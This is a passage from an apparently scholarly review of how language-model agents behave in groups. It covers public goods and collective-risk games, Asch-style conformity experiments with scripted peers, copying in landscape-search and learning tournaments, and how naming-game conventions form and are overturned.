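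The differences between models in a mixed group therefore did not lead to a division of labour. However, Maini and colleagues changed the habit by rewarding a Qwen2.5 model for keeping its number when it gave a coherent reason. The untrained model almost never kept its number and the fully trained one almost always did, but partly trained versions often solved the most games. A group needs some players to move while others wait, which is difficult for copies with the same fixed habit.

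This study also found that players running on the same model often submitted similar and sometimes identical numbers. The players could not see each other's numbers, so they were not imitating each other. The same model was responding to much the same prompt and feedback.

### Do models hold a fixed level of reasoning?

One explanation for such habits comes from level-k theory, which describes how many steps ahead a player reasons about others. A level-0 player doesn't think strategically, and a player at each higher level picks the best response to players one level below. The standard illustration is a game in which everyone names a number from 0 to 100 and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players average 50, level 1 names 33.3, level 2 names 22.2 and level 3 names 14.8. The equilibrium is 0, where further reasoning no longer changes the answer. In a well-known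 experiment, people's first guesses averaged about 37.

Teo (2026) argues in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* that a language model recalls a level that suits the type of game and keeps to it throughout play. Teo tested one family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, in sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion weights. In a ten-round public goods game with four players, human contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while contributions from models of every size rose, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round on average. The largest model gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end, but it almost always gave its usual amount when the prompt marked the final round.

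The evidence that these models hold steady is stronger than the evidence that level-k reasoning is the cause. In a linear public goods game, every player from level 1 upwards should give nothing, because that is always the best response, so steady positive contributions must have another cause. Results from the number game also only partly fit level-k reasoning. Guesses mostly fell as models grew, but the largest model guessed 44.4 at every temperature, which is two thirds of two thirds of 100 and doesn't match any of the levels that start from 50.

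Contributions can also stay flat when players respond to each other. Four players who started with the same contribution and copied one another perfectly would never change what they gave. In a separate test, Teo told models what the others had given on average and asked for their own contribution. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, had a response slope between 0.47 and 0.70, similar to human conditional cooperators, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model's slope was between 0.12 and 0.23. The largest model could therefore follow a stated average, even though its contributions hardly changed in the repeated game.

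The result also may not hold for newer models. Qwen3-235B, a much larger successor, skipped its last payment in the collective-risk game, so it responded to the round number. Teo cites a benchmark in which larger models stopped cooperating in a known final round, and suggests that this ability appears in models larger than those tested.

### Reasoning models that free-ride

A player can also see others cooperating and take advantage of them. In 2025, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reported that several reasoning models did this in a 15-round public goods game with seven players and 20 tokens per round. Each round, players first chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish each other and one without that option. The researchers counted anyone who gave 5 tokens or less as a free-rider:

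| Model | Average contribution | Free-riding | Chose the group with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 97.5% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 51% | 48% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 30% | 70% |

In one explanation, o1-mini wrote that the others had been giving around 10 tokens and that giving 0 would earn it the most. If that describes how it chose, its partners' contributions led it to give nothing. But o1-mini's contributions also fell towards zero over the game, and because the other players ran on the same model, the decline could equally come from players copying each other's falling contributions.

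Not all the reasoning models free-rode. o3-mini never did at medium effort, and at low and medium effort it mostly defaulted to a fixed contribution of about 10 tokens. The models that free-rode most also chose the group with sanctions less often, so they faced less risk of punishment. All of these models date from early 2025 or before. In the prisoner's dilemma games described earlier, reasoning models adjusted more to generous and extortionate partners than the other models did. Reasoning may make a model more likely to act on what its partners do, but whether it matches or exploits them depends on what the game rewards.

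### What favours convergence and what favours compensation

The most obvious difference between these games and those in which players became more like their partners is the payoffs. In the collective-risk and number-guessing games, the group needs a particular total. The more its partners provide, the less a player needs to, and matching a generous partner wastes money or overshoots. In a linear public goods game such as the Hierarchical Game, where Qwen gave far more among cooperative partners than in silent self-play, a player's contribution helps the group just as much when others give generously, though the player still earns more by keeping its tokens.

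Players in the Hierarchical Game could also exchange messages, while those in the collective-risk game could not. Messages let players agree on an amount, and might have let five Gemini players ask a sixth to make its last payment. But convergence probably doesn't require messages. In Hu and colleagues' linear game, which had no messages, players kept contributing when scripted partners gave everything, although those partners had also made them richer.

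An obvious fair share may keep players giving the same amount whatever their partners do. In the collective-risk game, 2 per round is one of only three allowed payments, it divides the target equally, and the basic prompt mentions it. Players have more reason to look at what others are doing in a game without such a number. Imitation also depends on what players can see, because a player who knows only the group's error can correct it but can't copy a partner's move.

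The experiments so far differ in several of these features at once, and in the models they used. A direct test would keep the same models and scripted partners and change one feature at a time. Luna, for example, gave least when its partners gave most. A test could first remove the target and have every unit in the pool earn a return. If Luna still didn't follow its partners, the next step would be to let them explain their contributions as well.

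## Why models follow their peers

In a game, a player may follow its partners for several reasons at once, because every move also changes what the players earn. Judgement tasks are simpler. A model answers a question that has a right answer, reads its peers' answers, and answers again. Nobody gains or loses points, so payoffs can't explain why a model switches from a right answer to its peers' wrong one.

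The design comes from the psychologist Solomon Asch, who in the 1950s asked people which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Before each participant replied, several actors named the same wrong line. Participants went along with them in about 32% of these trials, but in only about 5.5% of trials in which one actor gave the right answer, according to Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani's *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026). With language models, the experimenter writes the actors' answers into the prompt.

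### Four possible causes

A model might treat its peers' answers as evidence, as a person who is unsure of the way might trust a passer-by. It might have learned to defer, because companies train assistants on people's ratings, and people tend to favour answers that agree with them. It might just be continuing a pattern, since after five lines ending in "B", another "B" is a likely continuation. Finally, the peers' identity might matter, whatever they know about the question. These causes can combine, but they predict different things:

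| Cause | A model should follow its peers more when | It should not matter |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | it is unsure, their answer is plausible or they seem well informed | how often one source repeats the answer |
| Trained deference | it has had more training to please people, and the peers are people | whether the answer is plausible |
| Pattern continuation | the same answer appears many times in the prompt | who gives the answer, or whether anyone does |
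| Identity | the peers belong to its own group | what that group knows about the question |

### Early measurements

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, introduced BenchForm, a benchmark of 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions. They tested 11 models, first alone and then in four situations where six scripted peers answered before the model did. Under Correct Guidance the peers were right, and under Wrong Guidance they all gave the same wrong answer. Trust and Doubt added earlier rounds of discussion. Under Trust, the peers were right in those rounds and wrong in the last one, and Doubt reversed this order. Nobody told the model which answers had been correct.

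The conformity rate is the share of questions a model answered correctly alone but wrongly with peers:

| Model | Wrong Guidance | Trust | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 39.7% | 28.4% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2 72B | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% | 26.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |

The highest rates are in the Doubt column, but the peers there were right in the last round, so a model that got the question wrong had moved away from the majority rather than conformed to it. The Doubt results suggest that models take account of their peers' record, which fits the evidence explanation. Llama 3 70B's conformity rate under Trust also fits, rising from 33.9% after one earlier round to 44.4% after five. Gemma, however, made fewer mistakes under Trust than under Wrong Guidance, so a good record does not always make peers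 more influential.

Some models almost always follow their peers, whether the peers are right or wrong. Qwen2 7B adopted the right answer on 98.7% of the questions it had got wrong alone, and gave up a right answer in 95.3% of cases when its peers were wrong. The much larger Qwen2 72B was more independent, staying right under both Trust and Doubt on 57.6% of the questions it could answer alone, compared with 19.6% for the 7B version.

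Asking the models why they followed their peers explained little. Weng and colleagues questioned two models about answers that counted as conformity. Llama 3 70B acknowledged peer influence in 160 of 254 cases, but Qwen2 72B did so in only 7 of 260.

A few months later, Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025), in *Herd Behavior*, measured how the effect of a peer's answer depends on its content. They worked mainly with GPT-4o mini on six sets of questions, three factual and three about opinions or social situations. They first calculated the probability the model gave to each option, then showed it one peer's answer. The model changed its answer in 48% of cases when the peer chose the model's own second choice, and in 29% when the peer chose the least likely option. These rates varied widely between question sets. When the peer chose the model's second choice, the model changed 9% of its answers on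 a set of school science questions and 69% on a set about world opinion.

The peer's background mattered less. Models changed 51% of their answers when the peer had a graduate degree and 46% when the peer had a high school diploma. They changed 55% when the peer was an expert in the question's field and 48% when the peer was an expert in another field. We would expect differences in this direction if models treated a peer's answer as evidence, but trained deference to authority could also produce them.

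### Plausible answers move models most

If models use their peers' answers as evidence, they should be hard to move towards an answer that makes no sense. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) tested this on six recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model filled the gap in a sentence 100 times to show which words it favoured. It then chose from four options: its favourite word, an alternative and two fillers. It did this first alone and then after reading that other participants had all picked the alternative.

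When a single participant used a word that the model sometimes used itself, that word's share of the model's choices rose by 22 percentage points. With ten participants, it rose by 49. For words the model had never used, ten participants produced a shift of 30 points if the word was close in meaning to the model's favourite, 24 if it was further away and about zero if it changed the meaning of the sentence. All six models conformed. With ten participants and a word the model sometimes used, the shift ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

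The models never switched to the far-fetched word, even though it appeared in the prompt as often as the plausible one. This is hard to explain if they were simply continuing a pattern or deferring to their peers indiscriminately. But several words can fit such a sentence, so models that switched to the plausible word were often choosing another acceptable answer rather than accepting an error.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, found that models were also more likely to adopt a wrong majority answer when they had been less confident in their own. Across 57 school and university subjects, the correlation between Llama 3 8B's accuracy and its conformity was −0.78, so the model tended to conform more in subjects where it was less accurate.

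In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) found that peers' answers helped models that started out wrong less than would be expected if the models treated those answers as evidence. Four open models answered alone and then saw the answers of six peers. Compared with a divided group, unanimous wrong peers raised the share of right answers that became wrong from 15.6% to 62.9%. Unanimous right peers raised the share of wrong answers that became right only from 32.7% to 51.5%.

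Part of this asymmetry comes from the comparison group. In the divided group, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. The right answer already had the most support, so the remaining peers could add less. In a related experiment, *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) used the same pool of questions and asked models to double-check their answers without seeing any others. Compared with that baseline, stating a wrong answer six times turned an extra 56 in 100 right answers wrong, and stating the right answer six times corrected an extra 56 in 100 wrong ones. A stated answer therefore had about as strong an effect in either direction.

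### Does repetition alone explain it?

Zhu and colleagues provide direct support for pattern continuation. They examined Llama 3 8B's attention, the weights that determine how strongly each part of the prompt influences the next word. In a published example where the model conformed, those weights were concentrated on the letter that the other participants had repeated. When the researchers replaced the list of answers with one sentence saying that all earlier participants had chosen that letter, conformity fell substantially, even though the evidence was the same.

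Attention weights alone do not show what caused an answer, so the result from the shorter prompt is more important, but it may not generalise. Cho and colleagues also compared a list of individual answers with a count of how many peers had chosen each option. GPT-4o mini changed its answer about equally often with both, in 21% and 22% of factual questions, but the count made it more sensitive to which side was larger.

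Hu and Qu separated the repeated answer from the people giving it. Six open models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights answered a question, read a short block of text and answered again. In the main conditions, the text stated the model's own most likely wrong answer six times:

| Text before the second answer | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
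| An option that does not exist, no speaker | 15.2% |
| The wrong answer, no speaker | 66.5% |
| The wrong answer, from numbered people | 57.4% |
| The wrong answer, from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

Most of the effect therefore appeared without any peers. In an experiment that only compared a model's answers before and after it saw its peers, the whole effect would look like social influence.

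Simple repetition cannot explain these results either. Rewording each statement hardly changed the rate (65.9%), and an invalid option had almost no effect. In a smaller experiment with two of the models, one bare statement of the wrong answer overturned 91.6% of right answers, while six identical statements overturned only 74.7%. If the models were continuing a pattern, more repetitions should have overturned more answers. When the statements came from different named speakers, the rate rose from 51.3% for one speaker to 62.7% for six, as expected if each speaker added some evidence.

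Hu and Qu suggest that models treat a stated answer as evidence and weigh it according to how its source is described. In another test with the same two models, they gave six identical statements different source descriptions. Statements described as a "retrieved reference" overturned 98.9% of right answers, while those described as an "unrelated random string" overturned 52.0%. A careful judge of evidence would ignore a random string, so some of the effect seems to come from the mere presence of an answer in the prompt.

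"No speaker" may also be misleading, because a model normally receives its prompt from a user and could read an unattributed statement as the user's own opinion. This would explain why bare statements had more effect than statements from numbered people, and trained deference would remain a possible cause. But the wrong answer also overturned 67.7% of right answers when it appeared in what the prompt called a corrupted log, which a model has little reason to read as the user's opinion.

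### Has training taught models to defer?

Zhu and colleagues compared four models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Conformity fell in all four, sharply for Gemma 2 and Llama 3 and only slightly for Mistral and Qwen2, which had conformed little to begin with. It should have risen if this training taught models to defer to their peers. The drop fits better with the explanation that models follow peers by continuing patterns in the text, because before the training a model has only learned to predict text.

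Telling a model to be more or less deferential also made little difference. On factual questions, GPT-4o mini changed 55% of its answers after seeing those of four peers, and the figure was still 55% when Cho and colleagues told it to be agreeable or to be stubborn. The way they presented the peers had a much larger effect. The model changed 63% of its answers when the peers had graduate degrees and gave reasons, and those who disagreed with it were listed first. It changed 36% when the peers had high school diplomas and gave no reasons, and those who agreed with it were listed first.

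Soffer and colleagues also argue that deference is not the main cause. Training on people's ratings rewards a model for pleasing the user, not a third party such as a peer. A model that had learned to please people should also follow people more than other AI systems. In their experiment, models adopted a wrong answer more often when it came from AI assistants (17.4% of cases) than when it came from people (11.8%).

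That comparison is inconclusive because the AI assistants also belonged to the model's own group. As Soffer and colleagues point out, training may have made models take people more seriously than other outsiders. Instruction tuning also combines several kinds of training, and some may increase deference while others reduce it. A direct test would compare the same model before and after the training stage that rewards answers people like.

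### The listener matters more than the speaker

The peers in the studies so far were scripts, but Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, used answers from real models and measured how strongly each model influenced the others. They tested seven open models from four companies on three tasks: classifying statements as positive or negative, answering yes-or-no common-sense questions, and detecting sarcasm. In the first round, two models each labelled a text and explained their choice. In the second, one model, the judge, saw its own label and explanation alongside those of the other model, the peer, which had chosen the opposite label. The judge then labelled the text again.

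The researchers repeated each round ten times, because a model may not always give the same label. Suppose a judge calls a text sarcastic in 2 of 10 attempts when alone and in 9 of 10 after a peer argues that it is. That is a shift of 0.7 toward the peer. If the judge also calls the text literal in 8 of 10 attempts when alone and in all 10 after a peer argues for that label, the shift is 0.2. The text's influence score is the sum of the two shifts, 0.9. The maximum is 1, because the judge could move by at most 0.8 in one direction and 0.2 in the other. When only one direction could be tested, the researchers rescaled the score where necessary to keep the maximum at 1. They counted shifts away from the peer separately, as backfiring.

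A model's susceptibility is its average influence score as a judge, and its persuasiveness is its average score as a peer. Most scores were above 0.5, so one exchange with a peer that disagreed often changed the judge's answer. Susceptibility varied more than persuasiveness across models and tasks (standard deviations of 0.19 and 0.10), so the outcome depended more on which model was the judge than on which was the peer. In pairs of models from the same family, the larger one was not consistently more persuasive.

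Confidence did little to protect models from peer influence. Across models and tasks, higher consistency went with higher susceptibility, with a rank correlation of 0.61. In the sarcasm task, for example, Gemma 3 27B gave the same label in all ten attempts for about 98% of the texts, yet its susceptibility was 0.89.

This appears to contradict Zhu and colleagues' finding that unsure models conform more, but that study compared the same model across questions, while Laustsen and colleagues compared different models. A model can also be consistent without knowing the answer. In the sarcasm task, Gemma gave 92% of the texts the same label, although the correct answers were split about evenly between the two labels. It was probably repeating a default, and a default may be easy to overturn when a peer gives a reason.

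In some exchanges, the judge instead favored its own label more strongly. This happened in about 15% of exchanges about sarcasm, 12% of those on common sense and 7% of those on positive or negative statements, and in over 40% for some pairs. The effect was strongest for Qwen 2.5 72B. In further tests on sarcasm with Llama 3.3 70B as its peer, Qwen had an influence score of only 0.13. The score rose to 0.53 when the researchers removed both explanations, and to 0.76 when they removed Qwen's own earlier answer. These results suggest that Qwen was sticking to what it had written, not rejecting Llama in particular.

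In another test, the researchers swapped the answers, so that the judge saw its own label and explanation as the peer's and the peer's as its own. They used Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the most persuasive model on sarcasm. Both models gave more weight to gpt-oss-20b's answers, whether those were presented as the judge's own or as the peer's. The quality of the argument thus seems to have mattered more than its supposed source, as the evidence explanation predicts.

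### Peers from the same group

Soffer and colleagues told models directly about their peers' identity, which the swap did not do. They tested 12 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion weights. The nine tasks included a text version of Asch's line-comparison test as well as science and logic questions. A model first answered each question alone, and only the questions it got right counted. It then saw seven scripted peers who all gave the same wrong answer. Conformity means adopting that answer, so other mistakes don't raise the conformity rate.

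With unlabelled peers, the models conformed in 13.3% of cases. The researchers then told each model which group it belonged to and labelled each peer. The groups were either two arbitrary colours, AI assistants and people, or two model families:

| Groups | Peers from the model's own group | Peers from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue and Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI assistants and people | 17.4% | 11.8% |
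| Own model family and GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Average | 16.7% | 7.6% |

The colour groups are the clearest evidence that identity matters in itself, because being in Group Blue is unrelated to whether a peer knows the answer. They also produced the largest drop in outsiders' influence. In general, models discounted outsiders more than they favoured their own group.

The increase in conformity with peers from the same model family was not statistically significant (p = 0.086), although 10 of the 12 models moved in that direction. Llama 3.2 3B was an outlier, conforming in 40.8% of cases with unlabelled peers and less often with any label. The increase becomes significant without it, but leaving out a model after seeing the results weakens the test. The decrease for peers labelled as GPT models was significant with all 12 models included.

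In Asch's experiment, a peer who gave the right answer reduced conformity, but one such ally among unlabelled peers left the models' conformity practically unchanged at 14.1%. Conformity rose to 21.4% when the wrong majority came from the model's own group and the ally came from the other group. If models only weighed evidence, a peer's right answer should not have made them more likely to choose the wrong one.

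In the Hierarchical Game, by contrast, revealing the models' names made no difference, though cooperation there had little room to rise. The mixed groups also contained five different models, so no player faced a majority from its own family. Soffer and colleagues explicitly told each model that some participants belonged to its group and others did not, which may have a stronger effect than a list of names. By the later rounds, a player also has a long record of what the others have done, so their names may add little.

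Names did matter when Long and Teplica told players that they were facing their own model, but those players may have used the name to predict their partner's choice rather than to favour their own kind.

### The effect of reasoning

When Soffer and colleagues repeated their experiment and told the models to reason before answering, conformity with unlabelled peers fell from 13.3% to 6.7%. Identity also had less effect, with conformity at 8.1% for peers from the model's own group and 5.6% for outsiders. On average, neither rate differed significantly from the rate for unlabelled peers, although the arbitrary colours still had a small effect. Reasoning gives a model something to weigh against its peers' answers, much as Qwen's own explanation did in Laustsen and colleagues' experiment.

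But the peers in this experiment were always wrong, so a model that ignored everyone would have scored perfectly. Qu and colleagues also included peers who were right. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the harm from unanimous wrong peers, but it did not reliably preserve the benefit of right ones at the same time. Asking models to reflect on their answer afterwards made them less willing to change it at all.

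Asking models to double-check their answers can reduce conformity or increase it. When Weng and colleagues did this, Llama 3 70B's conformity rate in the Trust condition fell from 44.4% to 22.8%, but Qwen2 72B's rose from 30.5% to 45.0%. The effect seems to depend on how the model uses its peers' answers when it rechecks its own.

### From questions to games

In judgement tasks, the evidence explanation has the most support, while identity and the mere presence of an answer in the prompt have smaller effects. But in a game, a partner's move is often poor evidence about what a player should do. In a linear public goods game, for example, a partner's contribution doesn't change the best response. Moves are more informative when players don't know what works, as may have been the case for GPT-4o-mini in the shared fishery. They are also more informative in search tasks, where players look for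 the best of many options and, as in judgement tasks, can learn from what others choose.

A move in a game also has consequences that an answer to a question lacks. A partner who defects may be threatening to continue until the player cooperates, and one who cooperates may be offering a deal. A player can also free-ride on a generous partner. A model might therefore follow a peer on a question but do the opposite in a game. Llama 3.3 70B had an influence score of 0.53 when Qwen disagreed with it about sarcasm, but it hardly reacted to its partner from round to round in the foraging game of Okada and colleagues. The payoffs could explain this difference, but so could the fact that the partner in the game gave no reasons.

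Another difference is that players in a game can punish dissent. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) simulated such pressure using questions with no right answer, such as whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. They gave each of six models a private preference, then told it that others preferred the opposite. Four models voted with the others more often when the ballot was named than when it was secret. Five did so more often when told that the vote would count in a later evaluation. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to a named ballot but reacted strongly to the evaluation.

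These consequences existed only in the prompt, so *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) recommends a setting in which other agents can actually reward or punish disagreement. The Hierarchical Game is such a setting because managers can fine workers. Conformity there could be stronger than a question-based test would suggest. It could also be a best response, because a player who expects a fine for giving too little may earn more by giving what the others give.

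An experimenter could test the evidence explanation in a game without punishment or messages. Both versions of the prompt would show what scripted partners had contributed, but only one would state how much each token in the pool returns to its giver. Without that figure, the partners' moves would be the player's best clue to which choice earns the most. If players follow their partners because they treat the moves as evidence, they should follow them less when they know the return. If the cause is deference, a pattern in the prompt or a shared identity, knowing the return should make little difference.

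## What copying does to a whole population

Copying a successful player usually helps the one who copies. But if everyone copies, nobody tries anything new, and the whole group may settle for a mediocre option. In other situations, everyone benefits from making the same choice, such as when players need a shared name for something and any name will do. Researchers have studied both outcomes, but mostly with copies of a single model. Of the experiments below in which only language models play, only *Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) mixed different models, and it studied shared conventions rather than lost variety.

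### Sixteen players search one landscape

In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026) had groups of 16 players look for the highest point of a hidden landscape, a grid of 101 by 101 cells. Each cell is worth between 0 and 100 points, and only one is worth 100. In each of 15 rounds, every player picks a cell and receives its points. A player has three neighbours in a fixed network, and its prompt lists every cell that it and these neighbours have tried, with the points received. Nearby cells tend to have similar values, so a neighbour's success is good evidence about where to look. A discovery can also spread through the network, because a player who moves to a neighbour's cell reveals it to its own neighbours.

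All the language-model players ran on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. He and colleagues compared them with data from people who had played the same game on other landscapes, and with Bayesian players. These are programs that estimate the payoff of every cell from the tries they can see, then pick a cell that looks good or is still uncertain. A move counted as copying if it landed within a distance of three cells from a neighbour's choice in the previous round. The ranges in the last two columns cover landscapes of three difficulty levels:

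| Players | Copying rate | Correlation of copying with payoff | Average payoff in last round | Groups that found a payoff of 99 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, default prompt | 77% | 0.25 | 84–91 | 25–54% |
| Model, told to randomise its first choice | 86% | 0.42 | 93–97 | 62–76% |
| Bayesian players | 74–75% | 0.87–0.90 | 97–100 | 91–99% |
| People | 54% | 0.69 | – | – |

Variety fell sharply with this copying. By the last round, two players running on the model were only 2 to 3 cells apart on average, while people, who started about 43 cells apart, were still 10 apart.

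### Why one added sentence helped

With the default prompt, players picked the exact centre of the grid in 7,677 of 7,680 first choices. They had seen no moves yet, so this was a shared default rather than copying. The model may not have accounted for where the other players would start, or it may have a bias towards the middle of a grid.

All sixteen players chose the same cell in the first round, so the group learned no more than it would have from one try. Each player's record showed that cell and its payoff four times, once for the player and once for each neighbour. Copying could not spread any new information, and the players had little reason to choose differently from one another in the second round.

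The added sentence told players to choose their first cell at random. On the hardest landscapes, about 5% of cells pay 80 or more. A single random cell is therefore this good 5% of the time, but the chance that at least one of 16 independent random cells is this good is

1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 56%

In more than half of such games, then, at least one player would start on high ground, and its neighbours could join it there.

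The sentence applied only to the first round, yet it raised the average payoff by 9.4 points over the whole game and by 6.5 points in the last round. The default groups often failed to find the best region at all. The choice of network mattered much less, as payoffs varied by under 3 points across the eight networks tested. Shorter paths between players clearly raised payoffs for the randomised model but not for the default one, as we would expect if the default groups had few discoveries to pass on.

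The randomised players also copied more than the default players, 86% against 77%, and still did better. Copying was therefore not harmful in itself, but its success depended on the players' first tries being varied.

### Copying without regard to payoff

The Bayesian players that copied most also earned most, but among players running on the default model, heavy copiers did only slightly better than the rest. He et al. conclude from the weak correlation of 0.25 that the default model mostly copied positions, with little weight on what those positions earned.

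However, the copying rate alone is poor evidence of imitation. The Bayesian players have no rule for copying and choose cells where they expect a high payoff, yet about 75% of their moves land near a neighbour's cell and count as copying. The shared start also inflates the default model's rate, since any player who stays near the centre in round 2 counts as copying its neighbours. The correlation between copying and payoffs is also hard to interpret, because high payoffs can lead to copying as well as the reverse. A player who reaches the peak early and stays there with its neighbours earns a lot and counts as a copier in every later round.

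The low correlation shows that the default players often gathered where payoffs were poor. Either they followed their neighbours regardless of payoff, or 16 copies of one model responded to similar records in the same way. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by taking a saved prompt and lowering the payoffs listed next to the neighbours' cells, while leaving the cells unchanged. A player that copies positions would move to those cells as often as before.

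### When watching others doesn't pay

A group of players may also gain nothing from copying, even when they copy good choices. In *From Solo to Social Learning*, Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026) adapted a tournament that other researchers had used to compare ways of learning. The best strategies in the original tournament relied heavily on copying. In the adapted version, ten players, all copies of one model, chose among 25 options for 100 rounds. Each option's payoffs varied around a fixed average. Before choosing, a player could look up which option one peer had picked in the last round and the payoff it received. Each player worked for its own reward. Deciding whom to watch and choosing an option shared a budget of 4,096 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per round.

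A simple algorithm adds a bonus to the estimated payoff of options it has rarely tried, then picks the option with the highest total. A version that also used this rule to decide whether to consult a peer earned about 26 points more over the game than a version without peers, mainly because it found good options sooner. Watching peers could therefore help players that used the information well.

The three language models didn't reliably benefit from access to peers. Total reward changed by +1.5% for Qwen3-14B, +4.0% for Ministral-3-14B and −20.7% for gpt-oss-20b. Reward per token fell for all three, by 30%, 42% and 52% respectively, although only the drop for gpt-oss-20b was statistically clear.

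Unlike the players in the landscape search, gpt-oss players copied selectively. In 93% of comparable choices, the option they copied had a higher average payoff than the best one they had found alone. But once they could see good options, they chose those and stopped trying the rest. Each decision to copy made sense for the player, but it left the group with fewer discoveries to copy. Qwen had a different problem. Its players deliberated for so long that they completed a choice in only 81% of rounds, compared with 98% when they played alone.

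Jha and colleagues tried to fix both problems. Reserving half the budget for the choice itself raised Qwen's completion rate by about 20 percentage points. Blocking observation in 15% of turns and requiring players to choose an option they had neither tried nor seen led gpt-oss groups to explore more. With either change, players who could watch others still did not reliably do better than players who received the same treatment and worked alone. The models apparently also had trouble weighing what they saw against what they had found themselves.

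The same loss of variety appeared when players could improve what they copied. In another experiment, groups of five wrote and revised skill files, which are instructions that a model reads before it attempts a task. Players could also copy a peer's file and revise it further. By the end, the files in a group of gpt-oss-120b players descended from one first revision on average, compared with 4.8 when the players worked alone. For GLM-5.3-Flash, the figures were 2.3 and 5. Several players had worked on many of the files, but neither model became clearly more accurate in groups than alone when using the same number of tokens.

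When each GLM player had to make exactly four observations, the group finished 2.4 percentage points more accurate if the observations were spread over the whole game than if they all fell in the first ten rounds. By later rounds, peers had produced more that was worth copying.

Neither search study used a mix of models. Different models might start their search in different places, which would give a mixed group some variety without any added instruction. If they all tend to start near the centre of the grid, mixing them would not add variety at the start.

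### How a naming game produces a convention

In a naming game, players benefit from agreement, and no name is better than another. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, used populations of 24 players and a list of ten letters as names. The game repeats the following steps:

1. The program draws two players at random.
2. Each player's prompt gives the rules, the ten letters in random order and the player's last five interactions, with both choices and the points.
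3. Both players pick a letter at the same time. If the letters match, each gains 100 points. If they differ, each loses 50.
4. The program adds the result to both memories and draws a new pair.

Nobody sees the population as a whole, and the prompt doesn't even mention one. If a partner will pick a certain letter with probability q, choosing that letter earns on average

100q − 50 × (1 − q) = 150q − 50

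The best response is therefore the letter that partners are most likely to use, so agreement alone is not evidence of imitation.

Each population consisted of copies of Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All but the Llama 2 populations had settled on a shared letter after about 15 population rounds, or roughly 30 interactions per player. Populations of 200 players also reached agreement.

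Two simple habits explain much of this. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, Llama 3.1 repeated its letter after 99.4% of first-round matches and switched after 97.3% of mismatches. Once one letter is slightly ahead, its users match more often and keep it, while users of the other letter mismatch more often and switch.

Some letters won far more often than others, even when individual players showed no preference. Llama 3.1's choices between Q and M were balanced in the first and second interactions, but by the third it chose M 56% of the time. This bias came from how it responded to memories containing both letters. A player that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next in 85% of cases. With the letters swapped throughout, it chose Q in only 45% of cases. A model that treated the letters alike would have produced the same percentage in both cases. Testing players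 without any history would miss this bias.

### Overturning a convention

Once a population had agreed on one of two letters, Flint Ashery and colleagues introduced committed players, which were scripted to always use the other letter. In a comparable experiment with people, a committed minority of about 25% was enough to change the whole group's convention. The share needed to change a language-model population's convention ranged from 2% for Llama 3 (one player in 48) to 67% for Llama 2.

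The range depends heavily on which letter the population was using. Replacing a letter that the model is biased towards takes a larger minority, and some Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed players. These figures therefore reflect a model's bias between two names as well as the power of a minority. With ten names instead of two, *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* reports that minorities of 20% to 40% overturned the convention in seven open models, but even 40% was not enough in two others.

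The committed players' position in the network also matters. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 players on networks in which some had many more contacts than others. On the most unequal network, the median share of committed players needed was 3% when they held the best-connected positions, 16% when the experimenters placed them at random and 35% when they held the least-connected positions. Again, each population represented a single model. The committed players in all of these studies were scripts, so the results don't show whether players running on one model could impose their convention on a population running on another.

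### How group size changes a bias

Population size can determine which name wins. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied this with two names and four models. Running thousands of language-model players would cost too much, so they recorded how likely each model was to choose each name given each of the 1,365 memories a player could have. Simulated players then drew their choices from these probabilities. Each population again represented a single model.

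The words came from pairs with social meaning, and the simulations showed three effects:

- **Amplifying a bias.** Single players leaned towards one word, and the population adopted it more often than that leaning would suggest.
- **Creating a bias.** GPT-4o players had no clear preference between "White" and "African", but their populations favoured "African".
- **Reversing a bias.** A single Llama 3.1 player preferred "straight" to "gay", while populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

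For GPT-4o, the share of simulations that ended with "African" rose with population size:

| Players | Ended with "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
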